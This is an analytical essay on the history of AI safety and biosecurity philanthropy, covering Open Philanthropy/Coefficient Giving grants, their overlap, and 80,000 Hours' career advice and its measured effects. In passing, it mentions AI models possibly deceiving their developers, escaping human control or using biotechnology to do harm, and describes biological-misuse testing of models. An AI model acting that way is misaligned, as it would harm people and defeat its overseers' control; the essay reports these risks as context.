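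Counting narrowly still made sense because most work on reliability assumed that people could switch off and repair the system, and very few researchers were studying systems capable enough to prevent this. The claim that hardly anyone worked full time on catastrophic risk from AI was correct. It is much less certain whether the laboratories would have filled the gap themselves, as Karnofsky acknowledged in his own list of doubts.

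### The growth in grants, and what is left of the neglect

*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an analysis of 107 entries in the funder's database, found that the annual amount rose by about $9 million a year from 2015 to 2021 after inflation, but varied widely around that trend. A single grant could dominate a year's total, as a $30 million grant to OpenAI did in 2017. If the trend had continued, the annual total would have reached $105 million in 2025.

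Actual spending rose much faster. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports spending on technical AI safety, and the September 2026 update gives totals that also include security and field-building.

| Year | Technical AI safety | Technical safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million | $65 million |
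| 2026 | – | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million by September |

Other counts differ because they include different grants. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2024 at only $63.6 million. For 2025, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts about $400 million in 226 public grants, some of them from a fund that covers catastrophic risks generally. By every count, the sums are now far larger than in 2016. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is 16 times the gift from Musk that had made Karnofsky wonder whether there was anything left to fund.

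Other donors have also entered the field. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists expected spending for 2026 of $350 million from the donor advisers Longview Philanthropy, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit. With Coefficient Giving and the smaller funders, the total is nearly $1.8 billion, though some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated spending on the whole field at about $9 million in 2017. If returns diminish as 80,000 Hours assumes and nothing else has changed, a budget 200 times as large makes the next dollar worth a two-hundredth as much. That would lower AI's score by between four and five points on the organisation's scale for comparing problems.

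Transformative AI also looks closer than it did in 2016, which makes the problem more urgent, and researchers can now run experiments on systems that show some of the behaviour they worry about. In the 2025 letter Alexander Berger, the chief executive, says that technical safety research used to lack good questions to work on, and that by early 2025 its main shortages were of money and skilled people. The field's budget is no longer tiny, so the case for funding it now has to depend much more on importance and tractability. Coefficient Giving still describes the field as short of capable people and says that its own grants are limited mainly by staff time. If so, a skilled researcher or grantmaker can still add a good deal, while a small donor probably adds much less than in 2016.

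Berger worked on global health and US policy for most of his time at the organisation and was sceptical of the AI programme at first. In an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he said that the early AI bets had "aged really well". He has good grounds for saying this about the forecast behind them, since AI advanced faster than he and many others expected, but that doesn't show that the grants made a catastrophe less likely. Berger also says that research groups such as Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, would not exist without philanthropy. That is plausible for Redwood, but nobody can observe how much safety work companies and governments would have paid for if Open Philanthropy had stayed out.

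Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first in 2015, ahead of AI, but biosecurity received less than a fifth as much funding as AI in 2025.

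## What pandemic preparedness funding did for AI risk

Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme had advantages that its AI programme lacked: government experts to hire, universities and think tanks to fund, and real epidemics to learn from. The two programmes shared donors and managers, so the pandemic work could have made AI grants easier to justify, shown how to build a field, or trained people who later moved to AI work. Some evidence supports each of these effects, but most of it dates from after 2020, when the AI programme was already well established.

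### The first specialist and the early grants

In the job advertisement *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness*, Open Philanthropy sought a recognised expert to reduce the threat of major global disruption from natural or man-made outbreaks and from biological weapons. It hired Jaime Yassif. According to Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members*, she had been a science adviser at the US Department of Defense, where she helped oversee a programme to reduce threats from weapons of mass destruction. She had also worked on the Global Health Security Agenda, an international effort to help countries detect and contain outbreaks. Karnofsky had found no comparable pool of experts on AI risk.

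Yassif recommended and managed about $40 million in grants. *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021), a biography that a congressional committee published when she testified, says these grants "rebuilt the field". They paid for new biosecurity programmes at several think tanks and helped to establish the Global Health Security Index, which ranks countries by their preparedness for outbreaks. NTI's *Jaime M. Yassif, PhD* also lists leadership programmes for new specialists and new work in China and India.

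The largest early recipient was the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a research group in Baltimore that had studied epidemics and biological weapons since the 1990s. It received $16 million in 2017 and $19.5 million in 2019, and Open Philanthropy later added $10 million over three years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, received less money but hired Yassif, the programme's first leader. When NTI announced a $1.9 million grant for three years of work on catastrophic biological risks, it said she would carry out the new projects. She later became a vice president at NTI and stepped down at the end of 2025.

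A former officer of the funder was therefore doing work that the funder paid for. Such moves are hard to avoid in a field with so few employers, but they make it hard to find a disinterested judge of the programme. The claim that the grants rebuilt the field comes from the biography of the person who recommended them. Open Philanthropy might otherwise have checked it, but Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that it had put its impact evaluation work aside in 2020.

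Andrew Snyder-Beattie joined in 2019 and later led the programme. Under him, Open Philanthropy gave $2.97 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which lobbies for better American policy. Open Philanthropy also supported new technology. It gave SecureBio, a non-profit that develops defences against catastrophic pandemics, $4 million for its general work and another $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project to detect new outbreaks early.

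Smaller grants went to people at the start of their careers. Open Philanthropy's *BioBricks Foundation* describes a grant of $152,950 for a synthetic biology conference in Singapore in June 2017. Part of the grant paid for a fellowship, run with the Johns Hopkins center, for 30 early-career scientists. The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security institute, later received $2.9 million through Good Ventures for a biosecurity fellowship and policy work. Individuals could also apply for money to study or try out a job. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity Funding for Individuals* records $540,285 for this in December 2021, and Open Philanthropy lists two other rounds of $554,910 and $520,252. The three rounds totaled $1.6 million, less than the single grant that took Yassif to NTI.

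### Equal money, unequal numbers of people

For several years the biosecurity programme received about as much money as the AI programme. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) puts the movement's annual spending in 2019 at about $41 million for biosecurity and $40 million for AI risk. Both figures are rough and come mainly from Open Philanthropy's grants, averaged over 2017 to 2019. The $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 would account for about a quarter of the AI figure, so without it biosecurity spending would have been clearly higher.

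Using a survey of the effective altruism movement's members, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 96 of the most committed worked on biosecurity and 430 on AI. That is about $430,000 of funding for each committed member in biosecurity and $93,000 in AI. Where the money went helps explain the gap. Biosecurity grants mostly supported established institutions, whose staff were specialists in public health or defence and usually had no connection with the movement. AI had few such institutions, so its funding supported people from the movement and the groups they had founded.

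This weakens the idea that people who later worked on AI started in pandemic preparedness. If many had, a large group should have been working in biosecurity by 2019. Some could have moved to AI before the survey, but the programme was only a few years old and its first known fellowship had taken 30 scientists.

The AI and biosecurity programmes had earlier received similar amounts, but in both 2024 and 2025 biosecurity received less than a fifth as much as AI.

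### What COVID-19 confirmed

Open Philanthropy began its biosecurity work five years before COVID-19. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* estimates that the disease caused tens of millions of excess deaths over five years and shrank the world economy by tens of trillions of dollars. A large part of the case for ranking biosecurity first in 2015 was that governments had spent too little on a danger specialists had warned them about.

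The rest of the case concerned much worse events, and COVID-19 is weaker evidence for it. The disease killed well under 1% of the world's population, and most people who worry about human extinction worry about engineered pathogens. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, called the pandemic a warning shot and argued that the next event could be as destructive or substantially worse. COVID-19 was a good warning about how governments respond under pressure, but it gave little information about how likely anyone is to build and release something far deadlier.

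The pandemic also tested the work the grants had paid for. In October 2019 the Johns Hopkins center ran Event 201, an exercise partly funded by Open Philanthropy in which officials and business leaders responded to an imaginary coronavirus pandemic. The exercise identified real problems, such as shortages of medical supplies and the spread of false information, but it came too late for anyone to act on its advice. The Global Health Security Index, published the same month, did less well. It ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both went on to have higher death rates than many countries ranked far below them. In its defense, the index was meant to measure a country's capacity to respond and could not predict how leaders would use that capacity. It also stated that no country was fully prepared, though a government that took comfort from a high rank would still have been misled.

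Open Philanthropy made several emergency grants in 2020. Karnofsky listed support for NTI, a Stanford test of an antiviral drug, the Center for Global Development and 1Day Sooner, which campaigned to let volunteers join vaccine trials in which researchers would deliberately infect them. Open Philanthropy's regular programme also continued, funding the Johns Hopkins center, the Bipartisan Commission and Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that worked on laboratory safety. These grants were small compared with government spending on vaccines, and it is hard to tell whether any of them changed the course of the pandemic.

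In the same year, Open Philanthropy's team for difficult background questions worked only on AI. It had started with several questions about AI risk, then narrowed its work to whether transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades. It published reports on the computing power of the human brain and on when transformative AI might arrive. So at the height of COVID-19, the funder's main research effort was meant to improve the AI forecast that Karnofsky had relied on in 2016.

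### Money and recruits after the pandemic

Public money for preparedness grew after COVID-19, but less than many specialists had hoped. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries find and contain outbreaks. According to the Pandemic Fund (2026), its board allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026, and its first three rounds support 67 projects in 128 countries. In the United States, the Biden administration proposed a $65 billion preparedness plan in 2021, but Congress funded little of it despite lobbying that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped pay for. Founders Pledge, which advises wealthy donors, argues that governments have failed to act even after COVID-19 and that private philanthropy is therefore critical. Snyder-Beattie, one of the outside reviewers of its report, had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the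 record in Congress supports it.

Most large health foundations also fund different problems. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation each give far more to infectious disease work than Open Philanthropy does, but most of that money goes to existing diseases, vaccines and drug resistance. As a result, preparation for an extreme or engineered pandemic remained neglected even as more funders entered the wider field.

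Philanthropic money for that narrower work did not rise steadily either. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund in late 2022 removed a large donor to both pandemic prevention and AI risk. Open Philanthropy helped some of the affected groups, but its own assets had fallen by about half that year. Covid-19 did not lastingly increase its biosecurity budget, which at $30 million in 2024 was below the movement's annual average for 2017 to 2019, even before adjusting for inflation.

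The effect on recruitment is harder to judge. The pandemic made biosecurity a familiar subject and, according to an older version of the programme's web page, strengthened Open Philanthropy's resolve to prevent anything worse. Effective altruists still rated biosecurity among the most important causes in 2024. But the biosecurity team still said its field was severely short of capable people, and told applicants that most of its jobs did not require a background in biology. Evidently, many more people were interested in the cause than made a career in it.

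### Whether pandemics made catastrophic risk easier to fund

A grantmaker who wants to prevent extinction has to defend spending on something that has never happened. Spending on pandemics is easier to defend because a laboratory that can identify a new pathogen is also useful in an ordinary epidemic. In October 2013 Seth Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, told Open Philanthropy's staff that preparations would be more politically feasible if people could justify them by smaller and more common disasters. Open Philanthropy's 2014 survey of catastrophic risks includes notes from that conversation and uses a major pandemic as its first example. A cautious donor could approve of the whole category because of pandemics, and the category already included AI.

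The dates fit this explanation poorly. Karnofsky made AI a major priority in May 2016, when the biosecurity programme had no results to show and so could not have reassured anyone. He defended the decision by citing a forecast of AI progress, not the success of pandemic grants.

Ideas also moved from people worried about AI into pandemic research. Snyder-Beattie came to Open Philanthropy after five years at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he had been director of research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*. In 2017 he and Piers Millett published *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* in a journal for health security specialists. They applied Bostrom's argument about future lives to biological weapons, and estimated that reducing the risk of extinction would cost between 10 cents and tens of dollars for each year of life saved. Most spending on pandemic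 research had a more conventional justification.

The evidence that people grouped AI risk with pandemics is better after COVID-19. In 2023 Open Philanthropy renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks", because it thought AI and biological risks could do great harm soon, not only in the distant future. In the same year the Center for AI Safety, one of its AI grantees, published a statement that called AI extinction risk a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks". The statement listed pandemics and nuclear war as examples, and after COVID-19 readers already understood why pandemics belonged there. Leading AI researchers signed it, and newspapers around the world reported it.

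But this comparison would have worked even if Open Philanthropy had never made a biosecurity grant, because people had learned about pandemics by living through one. The disease and the publicity around it helped the case for AI risk research here, while the funding made no visible contribution.

### Whether the fellowships were a model for AI

The biosecurity and AI programmes both used fellowships to attract new people. The Singapore biosecurity fellowship took place in June 2017. Open Philanthropy chose its first class of AI Fellows, doctoral students in machine learning, in 2018 and had welcomed a third class by 2020. Because the biosecurity fellowship came first, the AI team might have copied it.

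However, Karnofsky had already included fellowships in his plan for AI in May 2016, more than a year before the Singapore conference, for reasons unrelated to biosecurity. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's 2025 letter that the AI field was so small at first that the funder mainly supported efforts to bring people into the field and early-stage research centres.

Fellowships were a common tool of American philanthropy long before either programme existed. The biosecurity fellowships gave working scientists and officials some training and a network in a field that already had jobs for them, whereas the AI programme had to persuade students to enter a field with hardly any jobs and then help create them. Staff who managed both kinds of grant probably learned from each, but there is no record that the AI team modelled its programme on a biosecurity scheme.

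### Who moved between the two fields

Some people and organisations did cross between biosecurity and AI, though their careers do not all support the same explanation.

Within the funder, Claire Zabel is the clearest example of someone who took experience of pandemic grants to a job in AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Claire Zabel*, she joined in 2015 as a research analyst and came to lead the team that develops the community working on catastrophic risks. She also oversaw the biosecurity team in 2018–2019 and again in 2023–2024. In 2025 she started a team at Coefficient Giving to plan for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. Biosecurity didn't train her for that job, since her main work had been recruiting people to work on catastrophic risks in general. Snyder-Beattie moved the other way, from an institute known for its work on AI to a biosecurity post.

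Jason Matheny worked at the Center for Biosecurity, the predecessor of the Johns Hopkins center, before he became an official in American intelligence research and later an important figure in AI policy. He now runs RAND, a large policy research organisation. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million to spend at his discretion, which he used for its Technology and Security Policy Center. Matheny's career shows that knowledge of biological threats can be useful in AI policy. But he left the Center for Biosecurity years before Open Philanthropy made its first biosecurity grant, so its biosecurity programme was not responsible for his career path.

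Organisations provide stronger evidence than individual careers. Gryphon Scientific, which received a grant in 2020 to fill gaps in laboratory safety, later helped Anthropic test whether its Claude models could assist someone planning a biological attack. SecureBio has built tests of what AI models know about virology, and AI companies have used them. In both cases, specialists in biological risk applied their knowledge to AI. Gryphon was an experienced government contractor before the grant, so it could probably have done this work without it. SecureBio depended more on philanthropy, so the claim that pandemic funding helped AI testing is more convincing in its case.

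AI companies now employ their own biosecurity specialists. Open Philanthropy's biosecurity fellowships and scholarships plausibly trained many of them, but this is unproven because no one has traced the recipients. Open Philanthropy wrote most of its grant descriptions when it made the awards, so they don't show where recipients later worked.

### Biological misuse as a test for AI models

When AI companies and governments began examining advanced models for dangerous abilities, biological misuse gave them something specific to measure, unlike the general fear that AI might cause a catastrophe. Testers can check whether a person with little training plans an attack better with a model's help than with an ordinary internet search, and specialists can grade the answers without anyone making anything dangerous.

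Biosecurity grantees helped to define the question of whether language models increase biological risk, and then disagreed about the answer. In its review of 2023, Open Philanthropy cited two papers as an example of disagreement among its own grantees. One reported that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and the other, from RAND, reported no increase in risk from the models then available. Critics had accused the funder of having too much influence on the debate about AI. It had funded groups on both sides of this question, so it had not simply paid for an alarming conclusion, but it had helped to decide that the question deserved so much attention.

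RAND's finding was about the models of 2023 and is no longer a good guide. In a 2025 Anthropic test, people who drew up plans to acquire a biological weapon with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people who had only the internet. A score on a written plan does not measure whether someone could carry it out, which also takes practical skill and equipment. But the result was high enough for Anthropic to release the model with stricter safeguards, and OpenAI made a similar decision about an agent it classed as "high" capability in biology.

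Pandemic work has helped AI risk research most clearly by supplying a danger that officials already understood and specialists who could judge it. It also gave AI companies a reason to test models before release and to set a level of ability at which they must add safeguards. They could then use the same procedure for cyberattacks or for signs that a model might escape human control.

Filtering dangerous biological questions does nothing to stop a model from deceiving its developers. People who think loss of control is the greater danger could reasonably worry that biological tests attract attention because they are easier to run. Companies might also have thought of biological misuse without biosecurity grantees. The US government had paid for research on biological weapons for decades, and anyone listing possible misuses of an expert machine would soon have thought of them. Pandemic funding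 probably made the tests appear sooner and improved them, but it is harder to believe that they exist only because of it.

### Separate arguments and competition for staff

Much of this history fits a simpler account, in which one funder built two programmes at the same time for different reasons. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on interviews with people in effective altruism and existential risk studies, and describes how many of the movement's organisations shifted from global poverty to AI risk. In this account, people did not need to take up pandemics first. None of Karnofsky's own reasons for funding AI depended on knowing about biosecurity.

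The movement's leaders also wanted AI's share of its resources to grow much more than biosecurity's. At a meeting in 2020, the year COVID-19 spread around the world, they were asked how the movement should ideally divide its money and labour. 80,000 Hours reports that their answers gave 28% to AI and 9% to biosecurity, when the actual shares were about 13% and 8%. Many of those present worked for organisations concerned with the long-run future, so they may not have spoken for the whole movement.

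It is less clear whether AI then took money from biosecurity. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) reports a quick check of Open Philanthropy's grants, which found that AI funding had risen over roughly five years while funding for its other catastrophic-risk areas had stayed about level. This suggests that AI's extra money did not come from those areas. However, a reader objected that several well-known groups working on other catastrophic risks had shrunk. The check also left out other funders. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (JuanGarcia, 2025) reports that one of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave about $29 million to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity in 2025. These figures show a strong preference for AI, but they cannot show what the donors would have given to biosecurity if AI had seemed less urgent.

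Competition for people is more direct, since each person can hold only one full-time job. Zabel moved from overseeing biosecurity to planning for AI. Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's letter that some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at AI companies, which they see as about as useful as making grants. He was describing recruitment across the organisation, but a biologist who knows how to test AI models has the same choice. Each biologist who takes an AI safety job strengthens work on AI-related biological risk but may leave a gap in work on vaccines, masks or disease surveillance.

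### How AI brought money back to biosecurity

Since 2025 the influence has increasingly run from AI to biosecurity. In April 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for work on engineered biological threats, citing progress in AI as a main reason for urgency. It warned that AI could help malicious people develop new weapons and that capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology to do harm. The second possibility connects pandemics with the fear of losing control of AI, because a hostile system would need some way to act on the physical world. The call also mentions mirror bacteria, artificial organisms that scientists might one day create with good intentions and that could be a danger even without AI.

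The team expected to give more than $100 million in 2026, and by September it had given more than twice its 2025 total. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* includes safeguards for AI and biotechnology as well as clean air and protective equipment. Snyder-Beattie's wider plan has four parts: better masks and respirators, buildings that resist the spread of disease, systems that can detect unknown pathogens, and faster development of medical treatments.

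These defences do not depend on who or what started an outbreak. A good supply of respirators would protect hospital staff from a natural disease, a terrorist's weapon or a pathogen designed with an AI system's help. Biosecurity can therefore reduce one of the harms that AI might cause even if every attempt to make the models safe fails. This benefit exists even if nobody moved between the two fields, and it may matter more than the programme's influence on how people studied AI.

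Funding grew faster than the number of people available to use it. Coefficient Giving says that pandemic preparedness and AI risk both have more promising projects than people to work on them. In its 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, it refers people without a project to a separate fund that will pay for them to change careers.

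## 80,000 Hours and the advice to work on AI risk

80,000 Hours, the career advice organisation that MacAskill and Todd founded in 2011, is named after the number of hours in a typical working life. The non-profit publishes articles, videos and a podcast, gives free one-to-one advice, runs a job board and suggests candidates to employers. In 2024 it spent about $10.4 million, its website had 6.6 million visits and its advisers held 1,317 calls. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, so the main donor to AI risk research also helps pay for advice to work on it.

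### From earning to give to AI risk

In its early years 80,000 Hours was best known for recommending "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. By December 2013 it knew of 107 people who had changed their career plans because of its work. 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* reports that 39 of them were earning to give and together expected to donate more than £2.5 million over the next three years. In a random sample of 20 people who had changed their plans, 12 had become more likely to earn to give and only three more likely to work on reducing existential risk.

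By 2016, the career changes that 80,000 Hours counted as its biggest successes were mostly moves into direct work on a problem. Its *End of year update on plan changes* classifies the 32 changes from 2015 and 2016 that staff scored highest. Sixteen people had gone to work for effective altruist organisations, five were earning to give, and four had moved towards AI safety, including one who had begun graduate study in machine learning.

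80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* dates its ranking of AI as the most pressing problem to 2016, the year Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. The 80,000 Hours archive shows that practical guidance followed, with an AI safety syllabus in August 2016, a guide to AI policy work in June 2017 and a guide for machine-learning engineers in November 2018.

80,000 Hours continued to recommend earning to give to some people, and used Sam Bankman-Fried as a positive example. After his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, 80,000 Hours (2023) said it regretted using him as an example. The edition of its career guide published later in 2023 presents him as a cautionary tale.

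### Why people came to seem scarcer than money

In an appeal to donors, 80,000 Hours said that it aimed to fill gaps in talent rather than funding. The reasoning is clearest in AI risk, where Open Philanthropy in 2016 had more money than it could spend on projects that were ready for funding. A programmer who gave $20,000 a year would therefore have added little, while someone able to lead a research project could have put some of the unspent money to use.

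The scores that 80,000 Hours staff gave to career changes imply a rough exchange rate between talent and money. In notes to its 2018 review, the organisation gave about 100 points to someone who, partly because of its advice, became an AI strategy researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute or OpenAI. Someone earning to give needed a realistic prospect of making over $1 million a year to score as much. Someone on course to earn about $200,000 scored 10. These figures were the judgements of staff, who acknowledged "hugely different views" within the movement about what extra funding was worth. The scores therefore show how strongly 80,000 Hours believed that talent was scarcer than money, but they are not evidence that this belief was correct.

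Many people wanted the jobs, but there was a shortage of people with particular skills. 80,000 Hours closed applications for advice during most of 2018, and more than 3,800 people joined the waiting list. It invited 2,098 of them to apply, 23% did so, and it placed 16% of those applications, or about 77 people, in its top category. In 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, a member of staff who has hired several people describes having 500 applications to get through. A field can be short of talent and still reject nearly everyone who applies, so anyone who reads "talent gap" as a promise of a job is likely to be disappointed. 80,000 Hours listed demoralising some of its readers among its problems in 2018.

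### From a ranking of problems to a choice of job

80,000 Hours starts a career recommendation by assessing a problem's importance, neglectedness and tractability. It argues that AI is important because it could lead to human extinction or leave humanity unable to shape its own future (80,000 Hours, 2026). It considers the problem neglected because only a few thousand people work on it, compared with millions on conventional social issues. It considers the problem tractable because governments and companies are still forming the laws and norms around AI, so people can influence them. This last argument is the weakest, because people could influence laws and norms now without knowing which ones would reduce the risk.

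The adviser then considers personal fit, or how well someone is likely to do in a particular job. Suppose work on AI risk does ten times as much good as work on another problem for someone equally good at both. A person only a fifth as effective in AI should still choose it, because they would do twice as much good there, but a person a twentieth as effective should not, because they would do half as much. Such differences may be common, since 80,000 Hours believes that in the most important fields a few people often achieve far more than the rest. People early in their careers must also consider career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that will help them later.

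In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager argues that a person's fit for a job usually depends on the type of role rather than the cause, because every field needs people in operations, strategy and communications. This is convincing for a young accountant, but less so for someone who has spent 20 years on malaria control, whose knowledge of mosquitoes and health ministries would be of little use in an AI laboratory.

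### A computer science graduate in 2017

Someone who finished a computer science degree in 2017 and found the 80,000 Hours website could start with its career guide, which applied the ideas of effective altruism to choosing a job. If they followed the guide and compared problems before employers, they would find AI at the top of the list of problems. They could then study the safety syllabus or read the policy guide, which described another way into the field.

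A graduate would have had at least three serious options: graduate study in machine learning, a junior policy job, or "earning to give" by taking a well-paid programming job and donating much of the income. On 80,000 Hours' 2018 scale, starting graduate school to work on AI safety scored about 10. An entry-level policy job aimed at a pressing problem could score the same, and so could switching to earning to give while on course for a $200,000 salary. With the scores so close, the choice would depend mainly on fit. A graduate who enjoyed open-ended research would have good reason to choose the doctorate.

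An adviser could then look for mistakes in the plan and introduce the graduate to people in the field. Zac Kenton, whose case appears in the notes to the 2018 review, followed a similar route. In 2016 he was doing a doctorate in theoretical physics and planned to stay in the subject. He discovered effective altruism through the career guide, decided to switch to AI safety and took a job as a data scientist. His adviser put him in touch with safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the time of the review he was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford, based at the Future of Humanity Institute.

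80,000 Hours found that people typically reported a change of career plan about a year after joining its newsletter, and that it took about two more years on average before staff rated the change at 100. A graduate who signed up in 2017 might therefore have reached a research post around 2020. Almost none of the most valuable changes happened without some personal contact with the staff or the wider community. In 2018, 80,000 Hours became more selective about whom it encouraged to enter technical AI research, and it recorded fewer moves into that work as a result.

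### Counting plan changes

80,000 Hours has long measured its effect by counting "significant plan changes". In the first evaluation, a person qualified if they had become at least 20 percentage points more or less likely to pursue a particular mission, cause or next step. They also had to credit 80,000 Hours, and staff had to identify what had changed the person's mind. Someone whose chance of going to medical school rose from 55% to 75% would just have met the 20-point threshold.

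When 80,000 Hours (2014) asked users whether it had significantly changed their plans, 66 of 205 said yes. By November 2016, the running total in its *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015) had reached 1,854. That autumn, 415 people who had changed their plans said which problems they now meant to work on, and they could choose more than one. Although AI became 80,000 Hours' top-ranked problem that year, only 26% chose AI risk, compared with 37% for economic empowerment in poor countries and 36% for health in poor countries.

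From October 2015, staff also scored each change by how much good they thought it would do and how likely it was to have happened anyway. They later stopped counting the many changes that scored only 0.1, and by the end of 2018 they had recorded the following:

| Score | Example of a change | Number, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging 10% of income to charity | 1,986 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school aimed at AI safety | 133 |
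| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher | 20 |
| 1,000 | A similar move with about ten times the effect | 1 |

About 70% of the total measured impact came from changes scored at 100 or more, so most of the result depends on how staff judged about 20 people. 80,000 Hours also recorded five cases in which it thought it had made someone's career less useful, and said there were probably more.

In its 2020 review, 80,000 Hours reported 11 more top changes, after removing one that no longer met its criteria. It did not think it had produced as many changes in 2018 or 2019 as in 2017, despite a higher budget. Its leading explanation was that its rapid growth from 2015 to 2017 had brought in a new audience, including the people who were easiest to help, which would mean diminishing returns afterward.

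### Placements and surveys

Job placements are easier to check than intentions. By its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through its job board in 2024, and thought its records might capture as little as a third of the true number. If they captured a third, the total would be 426, or about one placement for every 13 vacancies listed that year. It later surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 new placements, according to its *Half-year update*. Its records go back to 2018, cover every cause on the board, and include fellowships and volunteer positions as well as jobs. The board supplied about a fifth of the top candidates for the 45 employers who gave usable answers, but it also sent more weak applicants than in 2024.

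In its 2022 user survey, 80,000 Hours asked which resource connected with effective altruism had most influenced people's careers, and 61% named 80,000 Hours. Of the respondents, 59% considered AI safety and policy among the world's most pressing problems. The organisation advertised the survey to its own newsletter readers and podcast listeners, and sent it directly to people it had already recorded as successes, so the results are weak evidence about a typical visitor to the website.

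Surveys of the wider movement are better evidence. In the 2024 EA Survey, 34% of respondents named 80,000 Hours among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections. It also ranked among the strongest influences in a 2020 survey. But these surveys probably miss most people who followed the advice and then left the movement.

### How much of the change was due to the advice

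Most of the evidence depends on people's own accounts of why they changed direction. About a quarter of the 107 people in 80,000 Hours' first evaluation knew the staff personally, and the staff thought they were more likely to have overstated their influence than understated it.

Many people were already heading in the same direction. In the 2022 survey, 61% of respondents had heard of effective altruism before they found 80,000 Hours. The 2018 notes describe Caleb, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government who was already committed to reducing existential risk when he asked for advice. An adviser at 80,000 Hours helped him look for better routes abroad, and he went to Georgetown University for a master's degree in security studies. Caleb put the chance that he would have taken this path anyway at under 50%, so the advice probably changed his career, though it did not bring him to the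 cause.

Credit is hard to divide even when all the facts are known. Suppose one group spends 49 hours helping someone change career and another spends one hour, and the change would not have happened without both. Each group can truthfully claim that the whole change depended on its help. If either group's help would have been enough alone, neither can claim this. 80,000 Hours used this example and said it had not found a better system for assigning credit. Student groups, conferences and courses often help the same person, so their claims can add up to more people than changed career.

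A person who takes a job may also displace someone nearly as good. The headhunting service, which sends employers lists of possible candidates, offers a stricter test of whether 80,000 Hours changes who gets hired. It ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025 and learned of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference. In 15 of the cases from 2025, the employer had not been considering the person, and the person had not applied by another route. One success in 20 searches is modest, but it is more convincing evidence than a much larger number of reported intentions. Lucia De Santis wrote in a hiring notice from summer 2026 that the service had helped to place more than 40 people since 2025. About half the people hired for the roles it searched for had never been in its database of 16,000 candidates, so employers were finding many suitable people without it.

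80,000 Hours also scores its own work. For the most valuable career changes, it asked donors and organisations in the field for estimates, but they mostly shared its priorities. A physicist who moves into AI safety will score 100 even if 80,000 Hours has overrated AI risk. It has, however, published unfavourable results. From 2023 to mid-2025 it spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorship, then cut the budget after concluding that the advertisements were not attracting promising users cheaply enough.

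The first evaluation suggested a randomised trial of 80,000 Hours' coaching. The 2018 waiting list would have made one easy to arrange, but the outcomes that matter most are too rare for a small trial to detect. Of the 278 people 80,000 Hours advised in 2017, four had reached a score of 100 by the 2018 review. If half of them would have done so without advice, a trial would need more than 3,000 people in each group to show the difference reliably, or about two and a half years of calls at the 2024 rate. The individual cases and outside surveys make it very likely that 80,000 Hours drew some people into AI risk research, but they do not support a precise number.

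### The 2025 decision to concentrate on AI

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also thought that there would be limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms became fixed, and that too few people were trying to do so. It planned to keep its old articles online, but to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and to do less to build the effective altruism community. It would still cover biosecurity and other subjects where they affected how well the arrival of AGI would go.

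Members mainly objected that the movement would lose an entry point for people with different priorities. One commenter under 80,000 Hours' announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, wanted a separate organisation for AI, with at least a small version of the old one kept under the existing name. The commenter argued that newer groups could not quickly replace 13 years of refinement, public trust and prominence in search results. The change might be unwise even if AGI was five years away, the commenter added, because the world would then need experts in nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work immediately, whether or not they accepted the forecast.

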